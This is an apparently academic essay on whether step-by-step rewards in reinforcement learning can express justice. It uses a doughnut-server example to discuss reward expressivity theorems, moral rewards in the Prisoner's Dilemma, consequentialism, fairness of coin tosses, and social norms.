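The returns of AB and BA have the same sum as those of AA and BB, because the same four terms appear in both sums. If AB and BA each had a higher return than both AA and BB, their sum would be larger. So no reward can put both acceptable histories above both unacceptable ones. This is a version of an example by Abel and colleagues in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. No reward works for this example, whether the designer's goal is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Adding one bit that records who got the first doughnut removes the problem.

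The same sum rules out a memoryless reward for consistency. Suppose the server may follow either "first come, first served" or "hungriest first", but must use the same principle on Monday and Tuesday. The returns of the two consistent policies again add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones, so no such reward can give both consistent policies higher returns than both inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues describe a similar case where an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. Treating like cases alike is part of the oldest definition of justice, and one of the simplest goals that a memoryless reward can't express.

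These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. It may therefore often be hard for a reward to express even treatment, since AB and BA are equally acceptable but differ in every round. A designer can check in advance, though, because Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

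Memory doesn't help with another of their examples, in which two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. Suppose A always arrives before B, and two servers both serve A first. One follows "first come, first served", while the other would serve A first even if B arrived earlier. Their histories are identical, so every reward gives them the same return. Anyone who thinks the second server is unjust even if its bias never shows will see this as a real limit on rewards.

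### Which axiom does the past break?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reject that demand by assuming that any preference between two policies must come from a preference between the histories those policies produce. Under that assumption, they work out exactly which goals a step-by-step reward can express.

Their starting point is a ranking of lotteries, each of which produces various histories with various probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if such a ranking satisfies four axioms, it orders lotteries by the expected value of some score u. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five if and only if its score can be built up from rewards:

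u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first event, h is everything after it, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the event.

| Axiom | What it requires | A demand of justice that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | The ranking doesn't go round in a circle | No obvious one |
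| Independence | Mixing two options equally with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A minimum average share for each person |
| Continuity | If X beats Y and Y beats Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | A wrong that no gain can justify |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An event can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it | A past act that changes what is due |

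History-based justice conflicts with the fifth axiom. If A got the first doughnut, it is better for B to get the second, so the formula implies that serving B is worth more than serving A. It implies the opposite if B got the first.

The two refusals are a subtler case, because B's lie may only weaken B's grievance. A small γ after a lie would have this effect, since A's refusal would then count for less. But the formula lets a past event change the weight of the future only as a whole, so a later theft by A from a third customer would also count for less.

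However, Bowling and colleagues note that the four older axioms are enough without the fifth if the reward may depend on the whole history. When event t follows history h, the designer can set the reward to u(h·t) − u(h), which is the change in score from the doughnut example. Dependence on the past is therefore an obstacle only because memory is always limited in practice.

Breaking one of the older axioms is more serious, because adding memory doesn't repair it. Suppose the rule is that B must get at least one doughnut on average and, subject to that, the total should be as large as possible. Plan X produces 3 doughnuts and gives B 1 of them, while plan Y produces 10 and gives B none. X is better because Y breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and plan Z, which produces 3 doughnuts and gives B 2 of them. With X, the average total is 3 and B averages 1.5.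 With Y, the average total is 6.5 and B averages exactly 1, so Y satisfies the rule and is now better. This reverses the ranking, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints of this kind can break both independence and continuity. Preferring to toss a coin for the only doughnut over giving it to either customer outright also breaks independence.

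### Justice before gain

Many people think some wrongs are unacceptable however much good they would do. This view violates continuity, because it implies that any gamble with even a tiny chance of such a wrong is worse than any option without one.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that rankings which satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not continuity can be scored with lists of numbers. The lists are compared in dictionary order, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of events. Its main case has a single outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than no chance. The paper is about safety, but the outcome could equally be that the server wrongs B.

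The first part of the score is then minus the probability of the wrong, and the second is the expected gain, counting only histories in which the wrong doesn't happen. A policy that gains 10 doughnuts at no risk scores (0, 10), and a policy that gains 1,000 with a 1 percent risk of wronging B scores (−0.01, 990). The safe policy is better because 0 is greater than −0.01.

A designer could try to get the same result with a single number by imposing a large fine for the wrong. In this example, a fine of 100,000 makes the risky policy worth 990 − 1,000 = −10, which is less than 10. But if the risk falls to 0.1 percent, the same policy is worth 999 − 100 = 899, and the agent takes the risk. However large the fine is, the agent will still take the risk if it is small enough. In a known and fixed environment, the fine may only have to deter a few possible risks, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept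 that a single number may be enough there.

Their framework gives justice priority, but it assumes that past events don't affect preferences about the future, so a designer who also wants justice to depend on the past needs to add memory. In the case with a single terrible outcome, the score is also unaffected by anything that happens after the wrong, which is the same weakness a yes-or-no rule has. The designer can again count the wrongs instead, which the more general version of the theorem allows.

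Strict priority also has a serious drawback. Nearly everything a server does carries some tiny risk of wronging somebody, so an agent with these rewards would close the shop if that lowered the risk by even one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues say that goals people would never trade off may be uncommon in practice.

### Goals without an end

If an interaction never ends, there is no last round in which to give a reward based on the verdict. Rewards in endless interactions are usually discounted, but discounting can distort the goal. Suppose the server gets a reward of 1 whenever B gets a doughnut, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Serving B in the first round and never again is worth 1. Making B wait for 22 rounds, then serving B every round forever, is worth only 0.98.

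*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses the average reward per step instead, which gives the two policies values of 0 and 1. It considers goals that no finite beginning can spoil, such as "B gets infinitely many doughnuts". Its method turns the goal into a reward machine, so that an agent that maximises the average reward also maximises its chance of meeting the goal. A second reward can then be used to choose among the policies that do this best, so a server could first make sure B is never abandoned and then give out as many doughnuts as possible. In the paper's tests, the method converged reliably, including in cases where methods based on discounting failed.

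The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A more general version also allows situations that the agent is bound to leave for good eventually. These conditions suit a machine that restocks shelves, but the gravest injustices are often irreversible, as when the server lets a customer starve.

A finite wait, however long, also doesn't change the average. The method doesn't cover prohibitions such as "no unprovoked harm", so something else would have to enforce them.

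### Teaching justice without defining it

These limits are less discouraging given Abel and colleagues' distinction between a designer's goal and the signal that conveys it. In the example of the server with two doughnuts, where the state records only the round, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for giving A the first doughnut and 1 for giving B the second. Without discounting, the total reward is 2 for AB, 1 for AA or BB, and 0 for BA. A server that learns from this reward will give each customer one doughnut, as the designer wanted. But the reward is absurd as an account of justice, because it ranks BA, which also gives each customer one doughnut, below giving both to one customer.

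*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the distinction in terms from linguistics. A reward is like a sentence, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards can produce the same ranking, just as two differently worded sentences can describe the same event.

One of their examples concerns intermediate rewards, which designers add to speed up learning. Someone training for a marathon might aim to beat yesterday's time. If only improvements counted, the best plan would be to keep getting slower and then faster. In the doughnut shop, an agent that earns 1 for every stolen doughnut it repays, and loses nothing for stealing, would do best to steal and repay forever. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. The extra reward must equal the change in some fixed measure of the situation,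 adjusted for discounting. If the measure is minus the outstanding debt, each theft loses the agent 1 and each repayment earns it 1, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

Whether a reward is adequate to justice depends on the behaviour it favours, which can change when the agent moves to a new environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a reward that produces even treatment in one shop may produce something else in another.

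### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used such signals when they trained pairs of learners on repeated two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selfish learners received their own payoffs as rewards, while others received rewards modelled on moral theories.

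| Type of learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus partner's payoff |
| Equality-seeking | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ sum of the payoffs) |
| Norm-based | −ξ for defecting after the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kind | ξ for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Here ξ is a positive constant. The utilitarian and equality-seeking rewards depend only on the outcome of the current round, and the kindness reward depends only on the learner's own action. Only the norm-based reward depends on the past, specifically on the partner's previous move. The learner's state includes that move, so the reward is still Markovian.

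The outcome-based rewards lead to very different behaviour towards a selfish partner. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 2, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Against a defector, a utilitarian learner gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating and the partner exploits it. An equality-seeking learner gets only 0.4 for cooperating with a defector but 1 for defecting, so the pair ends up in mutual defection, where both players get the same number of points but fewer than they would from mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues observed both patterns in their simulations.

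The norm-based learner has a reason not to betray a cooperator, but once the partner has defected, the learner's reward is 0 whichever move it makes. It is therefore allowed to retaliate but has no incentive to, which fits the neutral ratings of justified refusals in the Japanese experiments.

However, this reward takes only the last move of the partner's history into account, so a partner who defected for a hundred rounds and then cooperated once counts as a cooperator. It also leaves out why the partner defected and, unlike the measures of Molnar and colleagues, who ended mutual cooperation. If the learner defects first and the partner retaliates, the learner can defect again without penalty, because the partner's last move was a defection.

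In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), the same three researchers used utilitarian and norm-based rewards to fine-tune a small language model (Gemma 2, two billion parameters) on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model learned to act on these rewards, and the training could also make it unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. This is evidence that a language model can learn a rule about its partner's past from an explicit reward, without human ratings of its answers. But these games have only two moves, and in real disputes people first have to agree on what counts as defecting.

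### Can every moral theory be about outcomes?

Moral philosophers have a similar technique, called consequentialising. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Most people would say that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it does more good, which seems to contradict consequentialism. But a consequentialist can include the broken promise in the description of the outcome and rank that outcome lower. Putting the history into the state similarly lets a reward depend on what happened in the past.

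Suppose A may not break a promise even to stop B and C from breaking theirs. A single ranking of outcomes for everyone can't easily explain why, since two broken promises seem worse than one. In "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993), James Dreier solves this by letting the ranking depend on who is choosing, so that for A, a promise broken by A is worse than two broken by others. Rewards can easily depend on the agent in the same way, because each agent has its own.

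Constraints that depend on time are harder to turn into a reward. Suppose A may not break a promise today even to avoid breaking two tomorrow. If each broken promise carries a penalty of 1, breaking today's promise gives a penalty of 1 and keeping it gives a discounted penalty of 2γ, so an agent with γ above one half will break it. A lower γ would prevent this, but the agent would then give less weight to everything in the future. A consequentialist can let the ranking of outcomes change from day to day, whereas an ordinary return applies one ranking to the whole history.

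Douglas Portmore's "Consequentializing Moral Theories" (2007) argues that for any plausible rival to consequentialism, some version of consequentialism permits and forbids exactly the same acts. Portmore sees this as an advantage because it keeps both common-sense duties and the attractive idea that bringing about the best available outcome is never wrong.

Campbell Brown disagreed in "Consequentialize This" (2011). He argued that consequentialism would be empty if every theory could count as a form of it, and that some theories can't be recast as consequentialist. On Brown's definition, consequentialism must use the same ranking for everyone, which rules out Dreier's solution. It must also leave the agent with at least one right option in every situation. Suppose A has promised the last doughnut to both B and C. Some theories hold that A will do wrong either way. A designer can give both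 choices a reward of -1, but at least one of them will still maximise the return, and so will count as right if acting rightly means maximising return.

Even if Portmore is right about the verdicts, two theories can agree about which acts are right and disagree about why. One might say that A should hand over the doughnut because B has a claim to it, and the other that A should do so because outcomes in which A keeps promises rank higher. This difference doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs the right behaviour. But if justice consists of claims that people can make against one another, as the traditional definition suggests, then B's claim explains the ranking, and a reward that reproduces the ranking omits that explanation.

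### Right and wrong, or better and worse?

Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a related difficulty about what a reward can express. Philosophers distinguish evaluative terms, such as "good" and "bad", from deontic terms, such as "right", "wrong" and "required". Evaluative terms come in degrees and leave room for something neutral in between. On the account they follow, deontic terms have no degrees and no neutral middle. A reward is a number that can always be a little higher or lower, so they conclude that a reward signal can't itself be a judgement of right or wrong.

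They still leave room for right and wrong in reinforcement learning. An action can be right relative to a reward that stands for morality if it belongs to the policy that maximises that reward. Taken literally, this standard is very demanding because it makes every second-best action wrong. If ABBA scores 0 and ABAB scores −0.01, the server who chooses ABAB acts wrongly.

A cut-off would be more reasonable, and Abel and colleagues allow for one in a weaker version of their test. Acceptable policies may earn different amounts of reward, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Some goals that fail the strict version pass this one. But the reward only ranks the policies, so the designer still has to decide where to set the cut-off.

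Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single reward allows for only one kind of reason. In their example, adapted from Peter Singer, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why you owe your friend an apology. If saving the child is worth 10 and breaking the promise is worth −1, the agent receives a reward of 9, which doesn't show that it owes anyone an apology.

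A system by Noothigattu and colleagues has this problem. It taught the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts by learning a reward from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The learned reward for eating a ghost was strongly negative, but the same formula also rewarded eating dots. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that this leaves no boundary between moral reasons and reasons that come from the game.

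They prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward and rank the values in a strict order. An agent then has several kinds of moral reason, and a designer can see which one led to a choice. But a fixed order makes one value more important than another in every situation. Saving the child outweighs the dinner, but a promise to bring a diabetic friend insulin might outweigh a stranger's minor injury. Which claim comes first depends on what is at stake and on what the people involved have done or promised, so a designer would have to make the order of the values depend on the history as well.

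## Does justice belong to the history that happened or to the policy that produced it?

A promise or a payment can give one person a stronger claim than another. But sometimes two people have equally strong claims to something they can't share. If the server has one doughnut, and A and B are equally entitled to it, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to A. Yet either way, one of them gets the doughnut and the other gets nothing.

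In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) raised a case of this kind against the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 Harsanyi had assumed that the preferences of individuals and of their society all follow expected utility theory. He proved that if the society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its welfare must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Such a society ranks policies by the expected value of that sum.

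Suppose "A gets the doughnut" and "B gets the doughnut" have the same score, v. If A gets it with probability p, the expected score is

pv + (1 − p)v = v

The result doesn't depend on p, so tossing a fair coin gets the same score as always choosing A. This is true of any score for outcomes, so replacing Harsanyi's sum with another formula doesn't help.

*Fairness and risk attitudes* presents the case as a choice between two options in two possible states of the world. Under the fair option, the coin toss, person 1 gets the good in one state and person 2 in the other. Under the unfair option, person 1 gets it in both. If it doesn't matter which person has the good, the two options do equally well in each state. A principle called State Dominance then implies that the fair option can't be better overall, so anyone who prefers the coin toss must reject either that principle or this way of describing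 the outcomes.

Economists distinguish ex ante fairness, which concerns people's chances before a random choice is made, from ex post fairness, which concerns what people have afterward.

### Averaging before or after

The product of the customers' holdings can differ depending on whether it is calculated from expected or actual holdings. If A gets the only doughnut with probability p, the expected holdings are p for A and 1 − p for B. The product of these expected holdings, p(1 − p), is 0 when either customer is certain to get the doughnut and peaks at 0.25 when the chances are even. But once the server has handed the doughnut over, one customer has 1 and the other has 0, so the product of the actual holdings is 0. The expected product is therefore 0 for every p.

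With two doughnuts, the difference shows up in the opposite way.

| How the server allocates | Expected holdings (A, B) | Product of expected holdings | Expected product of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doughnut, given to A | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One doughnut, fair toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two doughnuts, both to A | 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two doughnuts, one toss for both | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two doughnuts, a toss for each | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
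| Two doughnuts, one each | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one doughnut, the product of expected holdings is higher for flipping a coin than for giving the doughnut to A. With repeated doughnuts, though, it is the same for taking turns as for letting the winner of one flip take everything. The expected product of holdings is higher for taking turns, but when there is only one doughnut, it is no higher for flipping a coin than for giving the doughnut to A.

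The conflict shrinks as the number of doughnuts grows. If the server tosses a fair coin for each of n doughnuts, the product of expected holdings is n²/4 and the expected product is n(n − 1)/4, which is smaller by a fraction of 1/n. With a hundred doughnuts, the gap is 1 percent. Chances therefore matter most when people compete once for something important, such as a donated kidney, or when a government decides whom to draft into the army.

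Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once, face the same choice. They can apply a formula such as the product to the returns from each history and then average the results, which gives the expected utility of the returns. Or they can average each return across histories and then apply the formula, which gives the utility of the expected returns. The usual advice is to use the first method if each run matters by itself and the second if people care about their average over many runs. This advice doesn't cover a one-off coin toss for a kidney, where people care about their chances even though there is only one run.

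### What a reward can't single out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markovian reward can make a random policy the only optimal policy. A reward determines which actions are best in each state, and every policy that uses only those actions is equally good. If tossing a coin for the doughnut is optimal, then giving it to A and giving it to B must both be best actions, so always giving it to A is just as good. Skalse and Abate's example is a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

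Adding memory to the state was enough to express justice as a reward when justice depended on the past, but it isn't enough here, because the same proof applies to the enlarged state even if it contains the whole history.

Skalse and Abate also study rankings of policies that depend on several expected returns, such as the number of doughnuts A can expect and the number B can expect. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of these returns. This excludes the product of expected holdings, and it excludes the minimum unless the same customer is worst off under every policy. They compare their theorem to Harsanyi's, which considers every possible lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while theirs needs only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

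The expected product is different because it averages a score for each complete history, and the server can receive that score as a reward after the last round. So if outcomes record only who got what, a reward with enough memory can express ex post fairness, but it can't express the preference for a fair toss, however much memory is added.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can express. Three of the 17 correspond to different views about what justice applies to.

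| What receives a score | A demand it can express | A demand it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Each history, with policies ranked by their expected score | ABBA is better than AABB | B must have at least an even chance of the only doughnut, and more than that is no better |
| The whole lottery over histories | B must have at least an even chance | Don't be biased, even in situations that never arise |
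| The policy itself | Don't be biased, even in situations that never arise | Minimise the risk of a wrong first, and only then maximise gains |

The limit in the first row follows from the same arithmetic as Diamond's case. An expected score changes at a constant rate as B's chance of getting the doughnut goes up. If the score rises as that chance goes from 0 to a half, it must keep rising until the chance is 1, so always giving the doughnut to B would score higher than flipping the coin.

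The lottery in the second row adds probabilities to the set of possible histories that the mirror-image rule compared. It still can't distinguish the earlier pair of servers, who would act differently only if B arrived first, and since that never happens, only a score for the policy itself can distinguish them.

More expressive objectives may be hard to use. A designer who averages several rewards before combining them may need one reward for each combination of state, action and next state to rank lotteries in every way that a score for lotteries allows. A shop with 10 states and 3 actions would then need 300 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive objectives in general. They consider only policies that depend on the current state.

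One of their 17 formalisms adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's own probabilities. If that term is entropy, a standard measure of randomness, and both customers have equal claims, the only best policy is a fair coin toss. But the entropy term also rewards randomness when one customer has a better claim. Suppose A has paid for the doughnut, giving it to A is worth 1, giving it to B is worth 0, and entropy (measured with natural logarithms) has a weight of 1. The best policy then gives A's doughnut to B 27 percent of the time.

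### Is the toss part of what happened?

Someone who thinks that justice belongs to histories can reply that the toss is part of the history. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Losing a fair toss differs in this way from being passed over, because someone who is passed over has been treated unfairly. If "A has the doughnut after a fair toss" scores 1 and "A has the doughnut because the server likes A" scores 0, the toss has the higher expected score. Diamond's preference is then consistent with expected utility theory.

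This reply also gets around the theorem about random policies. Suppose the server has a third action, which is to toss a coin and give the doughnut to the winner. If a designer rewards only that action, the best policy is to toss the coin every time. That policy is deterministic, because the randomness now comes from the coin, which is part of the environment.

But the reply depends on what the history records. B can't tell from one toss whether the coin is fair or has two heads, because "The coin came up heads and A got the doughnut" could be true of either. If the coin favours A 60 percent of the time, B would need a record of about 200 tosses to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test.

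The record could also state that the coin was fair, but that is a fact about how the coin could have landed, whereas the rest of the record is about what happened. Broome's method therefore lets us include a procedure's fairness in a history, but it doesn't show that the results alone contain it.

The new descriptions also cause a problem for expected utility theory. In Leonard Savage's version, people must be able to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. One such assignment gives "A wins a fair toss" whether the coin lands heads or tails, but a toss that A wins either way isn't fair. A defender of Broome could ask us to rank such impossible options anyway, though it is hard to know how we would.

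### Caring about both chances and results

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, describes two brothers, X and Y, who both love football. X finds one Super Bowl ticket and can either go secretly or tell Y and toss a coin for it. Saito analyses such choices with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracts one penalty from a person's payoff for having less than others and another for having more.

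Let the ticket be worth 1, with a penalty of 0.9 for being behind and 0.6 for being ahead. If X goes secretly, his utility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. There are two obvious ways to evaluate the toss:

- Average the utilities of the two results. X gets 0.4 if he wins and −0.9 if he loses, for an average of −0.25.
- Find the utility of the average shares. Each brother expects half a ticket, so there is no inequality and X's utility is 0.5.

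X keeps quiet if he uses the first method and tosses the coin if he uses the second.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows that each method leaves out one kind of fairness. Averaging the utilities of results satisfies the independence axiom, which rules out a concern for ex ante fairness. In the paper's example, you slightly prefer getting 8 while I get 5 to getting 7 each. But if this choice matters only when a coin lands tails, and on heads you get 1,000 and I get nothing, you might prefer 7 each on tails to make up for my bad deal on heads. That change in preference violates independence, because the result on heads is the same whatever you choose for tails.

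Finding the utility of average shares has the opposite fault. Suppose one coin toss gives both brothers a ticket on heads and neither a ticket on tails, while another always gives exactly one of them a ticket. Each brother has an even chance either way, so this method rates the tosses as equally good, but many people would prefer the first because the brothers win or lose together.

Both papers suggest a weighted average of the two methods. If the weight on average shares is δ, X's utility from tossing for the single ticket is 0.5δ − 0.25(1 − δ). This is more than 0.4 only if δ is above about 0.87, so with these numbers X must care much more about chances than about results before he will agree to toss.

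The same approach works for the doughnuts. With equal weights on the last two columns of the table, tossing a coin for the only doughnut scores 0.125 and giving it to A scores 0. With two doughnuts, a single toss for both scores 0.5, a separate toss for each scores 0.75, and giving each person one scores 1. Most people would probably rank the options the same way.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that anyone who cares about ex post fairness can't evaluate their own gambles independently of other people's. Suppose you and I bet on the same coin toss. I prefer that we win together, and I don't care about heads or tails in themselves. If you win on heads, I would rather win on heads than on tails. Now suppose my preferences about my own gambles don't depend on which side you win on. Then I must still prefer to win on heads when you win on tails. But that means I prefer that exactly one of us wins,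 which contradicts my preference for winning together.

Some evidence suggests that people value chances for their own sake. In an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, which Saito reports, 60 people could keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross or let an even lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. Someone who cared only about the two outcomes would choose the lottery only if they valued both equally. But some of the people who chose it may have been unable to make up their minds, so the experiment doesn't show that all of them cared about fairness.

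### Why a fair toss needs a memory

Valuing the toss creates a problem once the coin has landed. In a 1989 paper, the economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one treat for two children and tosses a coin for it. The loser points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister outright, so she ought to toss again. If she considered only the present situation, with one treat and two children, she would have to agree after every toss, and nobody would ever get the treat.

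The sensible answer is that the boy has already had his chance. But the mother can give that answer only if she remembers the toss. So even if justice is about chances, it requires a policy that depends on the past.

Fudenberg and Levine leave past actions out of their analysis and use "fairness" to mean fair allocation, not reciprocity. Memory is needed more when people's past actions matter. Suppose B has two doughnuts and A has none. In one history B has just stolen A's doughnut, and in the other B bought both. Suppose also that A may take back what B stole but not what B paid for.

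If A's policy depends only on who has which doughnuts now, A must take one with the same probability q in both cases. A therefore robs an honest customer with probability q and fails to recover a stolen doughnut with probability 1 − q. The two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. A policy that also depends on whether a theft occurred can avoid both errors. An observer who sees only the present situation has the same difficulty judging A, because retaliation and aggression look alike.

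As with the norm-based learner, remembering only the last move isn't always enough, because someone who started a fight can hit again and call it retaliation.

Judging policies still requires judging histories. If what agent A may do depends on whether agent B has wronged A, we can't say whether A's policy is just until we know which of the histories A might face contain such a wrong.

### A just policy with an unlucky victim

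Suppose customers pay in advance, and the server checks every order against a printed list. The printer leaves out one order in a thousand. One day it omits A's order, so the server sells the last doughnut to B. The server was as careful as anyone could reasonably ask, but A has paid for a doughnut and doesn't have one.

If the shop takes a thousand orders a day, there is a 63 percent chance that the printer omits at least one of them. Hardly any policy in a world with faulty printers would be just if every history it might produce had to be just. We could instead count whatever a just policy produces as just, but then A would have no claim to a refund.

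A good procedure settles what people are due only if nobody was already due something else. Before the server checked the list, A already had a claim to the doughnut, and the server's care didn't satisfy it. The loser of a fair toss, by contrast, had a claim only to an equal chance, and got one. Rawls draws a similar distinction between a criminal trial and a series of fair bets.

Luck can also hide a bad policy. Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" describes a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. The driver may kill a pedestrian who happens to be there, but if the pavement is empty, nobody gets hurt. Someone who judges only the driver's decisions will judge both cases alike, because the decisions are the same, even though only one of the histories contains a victim.

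### What the agent could have done, and what it meant to do

The rejected 8/2 offers showed that people judge an action partly by the options the agent passed over. Skalse and Abate give a formal account of objectives that depend on such options, though they don't discuss justice. They call a task modal if its reward depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. An example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can follow without ever going back.

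They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way as the modal one. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. For example, if the only alternative to an 8/2 offer is always 5/5, the designer can simply penalise 8/2. The same penalty would be unreasonable in a game where the only alternative is 10/0.

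Options that an agent passed over are therefore facts about the environment, and a history can include them if it lists the actions available at each step. In a large environment, the agent may first have to find out what was possible. Skalse and Abate sketch a method for this, though they did not build or test it. The agent learns how well it could do at various side tasks and uses these estimates in its reward. For example, a server could estimate how soon it could have served B and compare this with how long B waited.

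It is harder to say whether intentions belong to the history or to the policy. Suppose A knocks a doughnut out of B's hand. A may have stumbled or done it on purpose, and the movements could be exactly the same. But if it was on purpose, A would probably have reached further had B been standing further away, whereas a stumble wouldn't have adjusted to B's position. This difference is a fact about A's policy, because it concerns what A would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

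But the policy doesn't contain everything relevant. If A refuses to help B because A wrongly but reasonably believes that B lied, A's policy of refusing liars may be good, and the mistake is in A's belief. Motives can also stay hidden if the designer considers too few situations. A server who gives people what they paid for and a server who gives doughnuts to friends behave identically as long as all the paying customers are friends. To tell them apart, we have to ask what each would do when a stranger pays.

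Such questions can be easier to answer about a program than about a person. A tester with a copy of the server's program can swap the customers' names, or run the same decision thousands of times and count how often A wins. If the program behaves in the test as it does in the shop, the results are direct evidence about the policy, which B couldn't get from a single toss.

### Two verdicts on the same events

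The printer and drunk driver cases each raise two questions, and they are confusing only if we expect one verdict to cover both. The first is whether the agent acted as it should have, given what it knew and could do. The second is whether the person affected received what was due. An agent can act as it should even when the person does not receive what was due, and the reverse is also possible.

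| | The customer received what was due | The customer did not receive what was due |
|---|---|---|
| **The server acted properly** | The server hands over the right order | The printer omitted the order, so the shop owes the customer a refund but the server isn't to blame |
| **The server acted improperly** | The server tried to cheat B but misread the label and handed over the right order | The server gave B's order to a friend, so B has a claim and the server is to blame |

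The law often judges what happened separately from how someone chose to act. A shop that can't deliver what a customer has paid for normally owes a refund even if it isn't at fault. Someone who shoots at a person and misses can still be guilty of attempted murder.

We need the history as well as the policy to judge the agent, because the server's duties depend on who has paid and who has lied. Judging what was done to the victim can also require both. If B was due an equal chance at the only doughnut, we need to know the server's policy to tell whether B got that chance.

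A designer can still use verdicts about victims to train an agent. Suppose the server gets a reward of −1 whenever a customer doesn't receive a doughnut they paid for. A careful server that loses one order in a thousand averages −0.001 per order, while a careless one that loses one in a hundred averages −0.01. The careful server sometimes gets a penalty for a loss it couldn't have prevented, but its average is still higher, so training would tend to favor its policy.

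The average doesn't show who bears the risk, though. Suppose A and B place equally many orders, and the server can choose between two ways of checking them. The first loses one order in a thousand from each customer. The second loses two in a thousand from B and none from A. Both give an average reward of −0.001, so the reward gives the server no reason to avoid the second method, which puts all the risk on B. But B can object to that method even before any order is lost.

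## How do social norms make the past count, and does following them make a history just?

Shopkeepers seldom have to work out whom to serve next or when to give a refund, because social norms usually settle it. Customers expect to be served in the order they arrived, for example, and object when someone jumps the queue. Norms like these attach consequences to what people have done, so they seem to offer a way to base justice on history. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how such norms depend on the past, but philosophers still disagree about whether following them makes a history just.

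### What makes a rule a norm?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. "Wait your turn" is a norm in a group if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody obeys it. If all the customers at a new shop think that nobody else queues, they will push forward, even though each would rather have queued.

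In 2009 Bicchieri and Erte Xiao ran an experiment in which people divided money after learning what earlier participants had done, what they had thought was right, or both. When the two messages conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a similar definition with robots in mind: a norm is an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a common preference, because people don't demand it of each other. The demand can be weak ("frowned upon") or strong ("forbidden"), and it sometimes stays strong after people have begun to ignore the rule. Norms are also very specific to their setting. When people listed the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent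 of the norms applied to only one scene.

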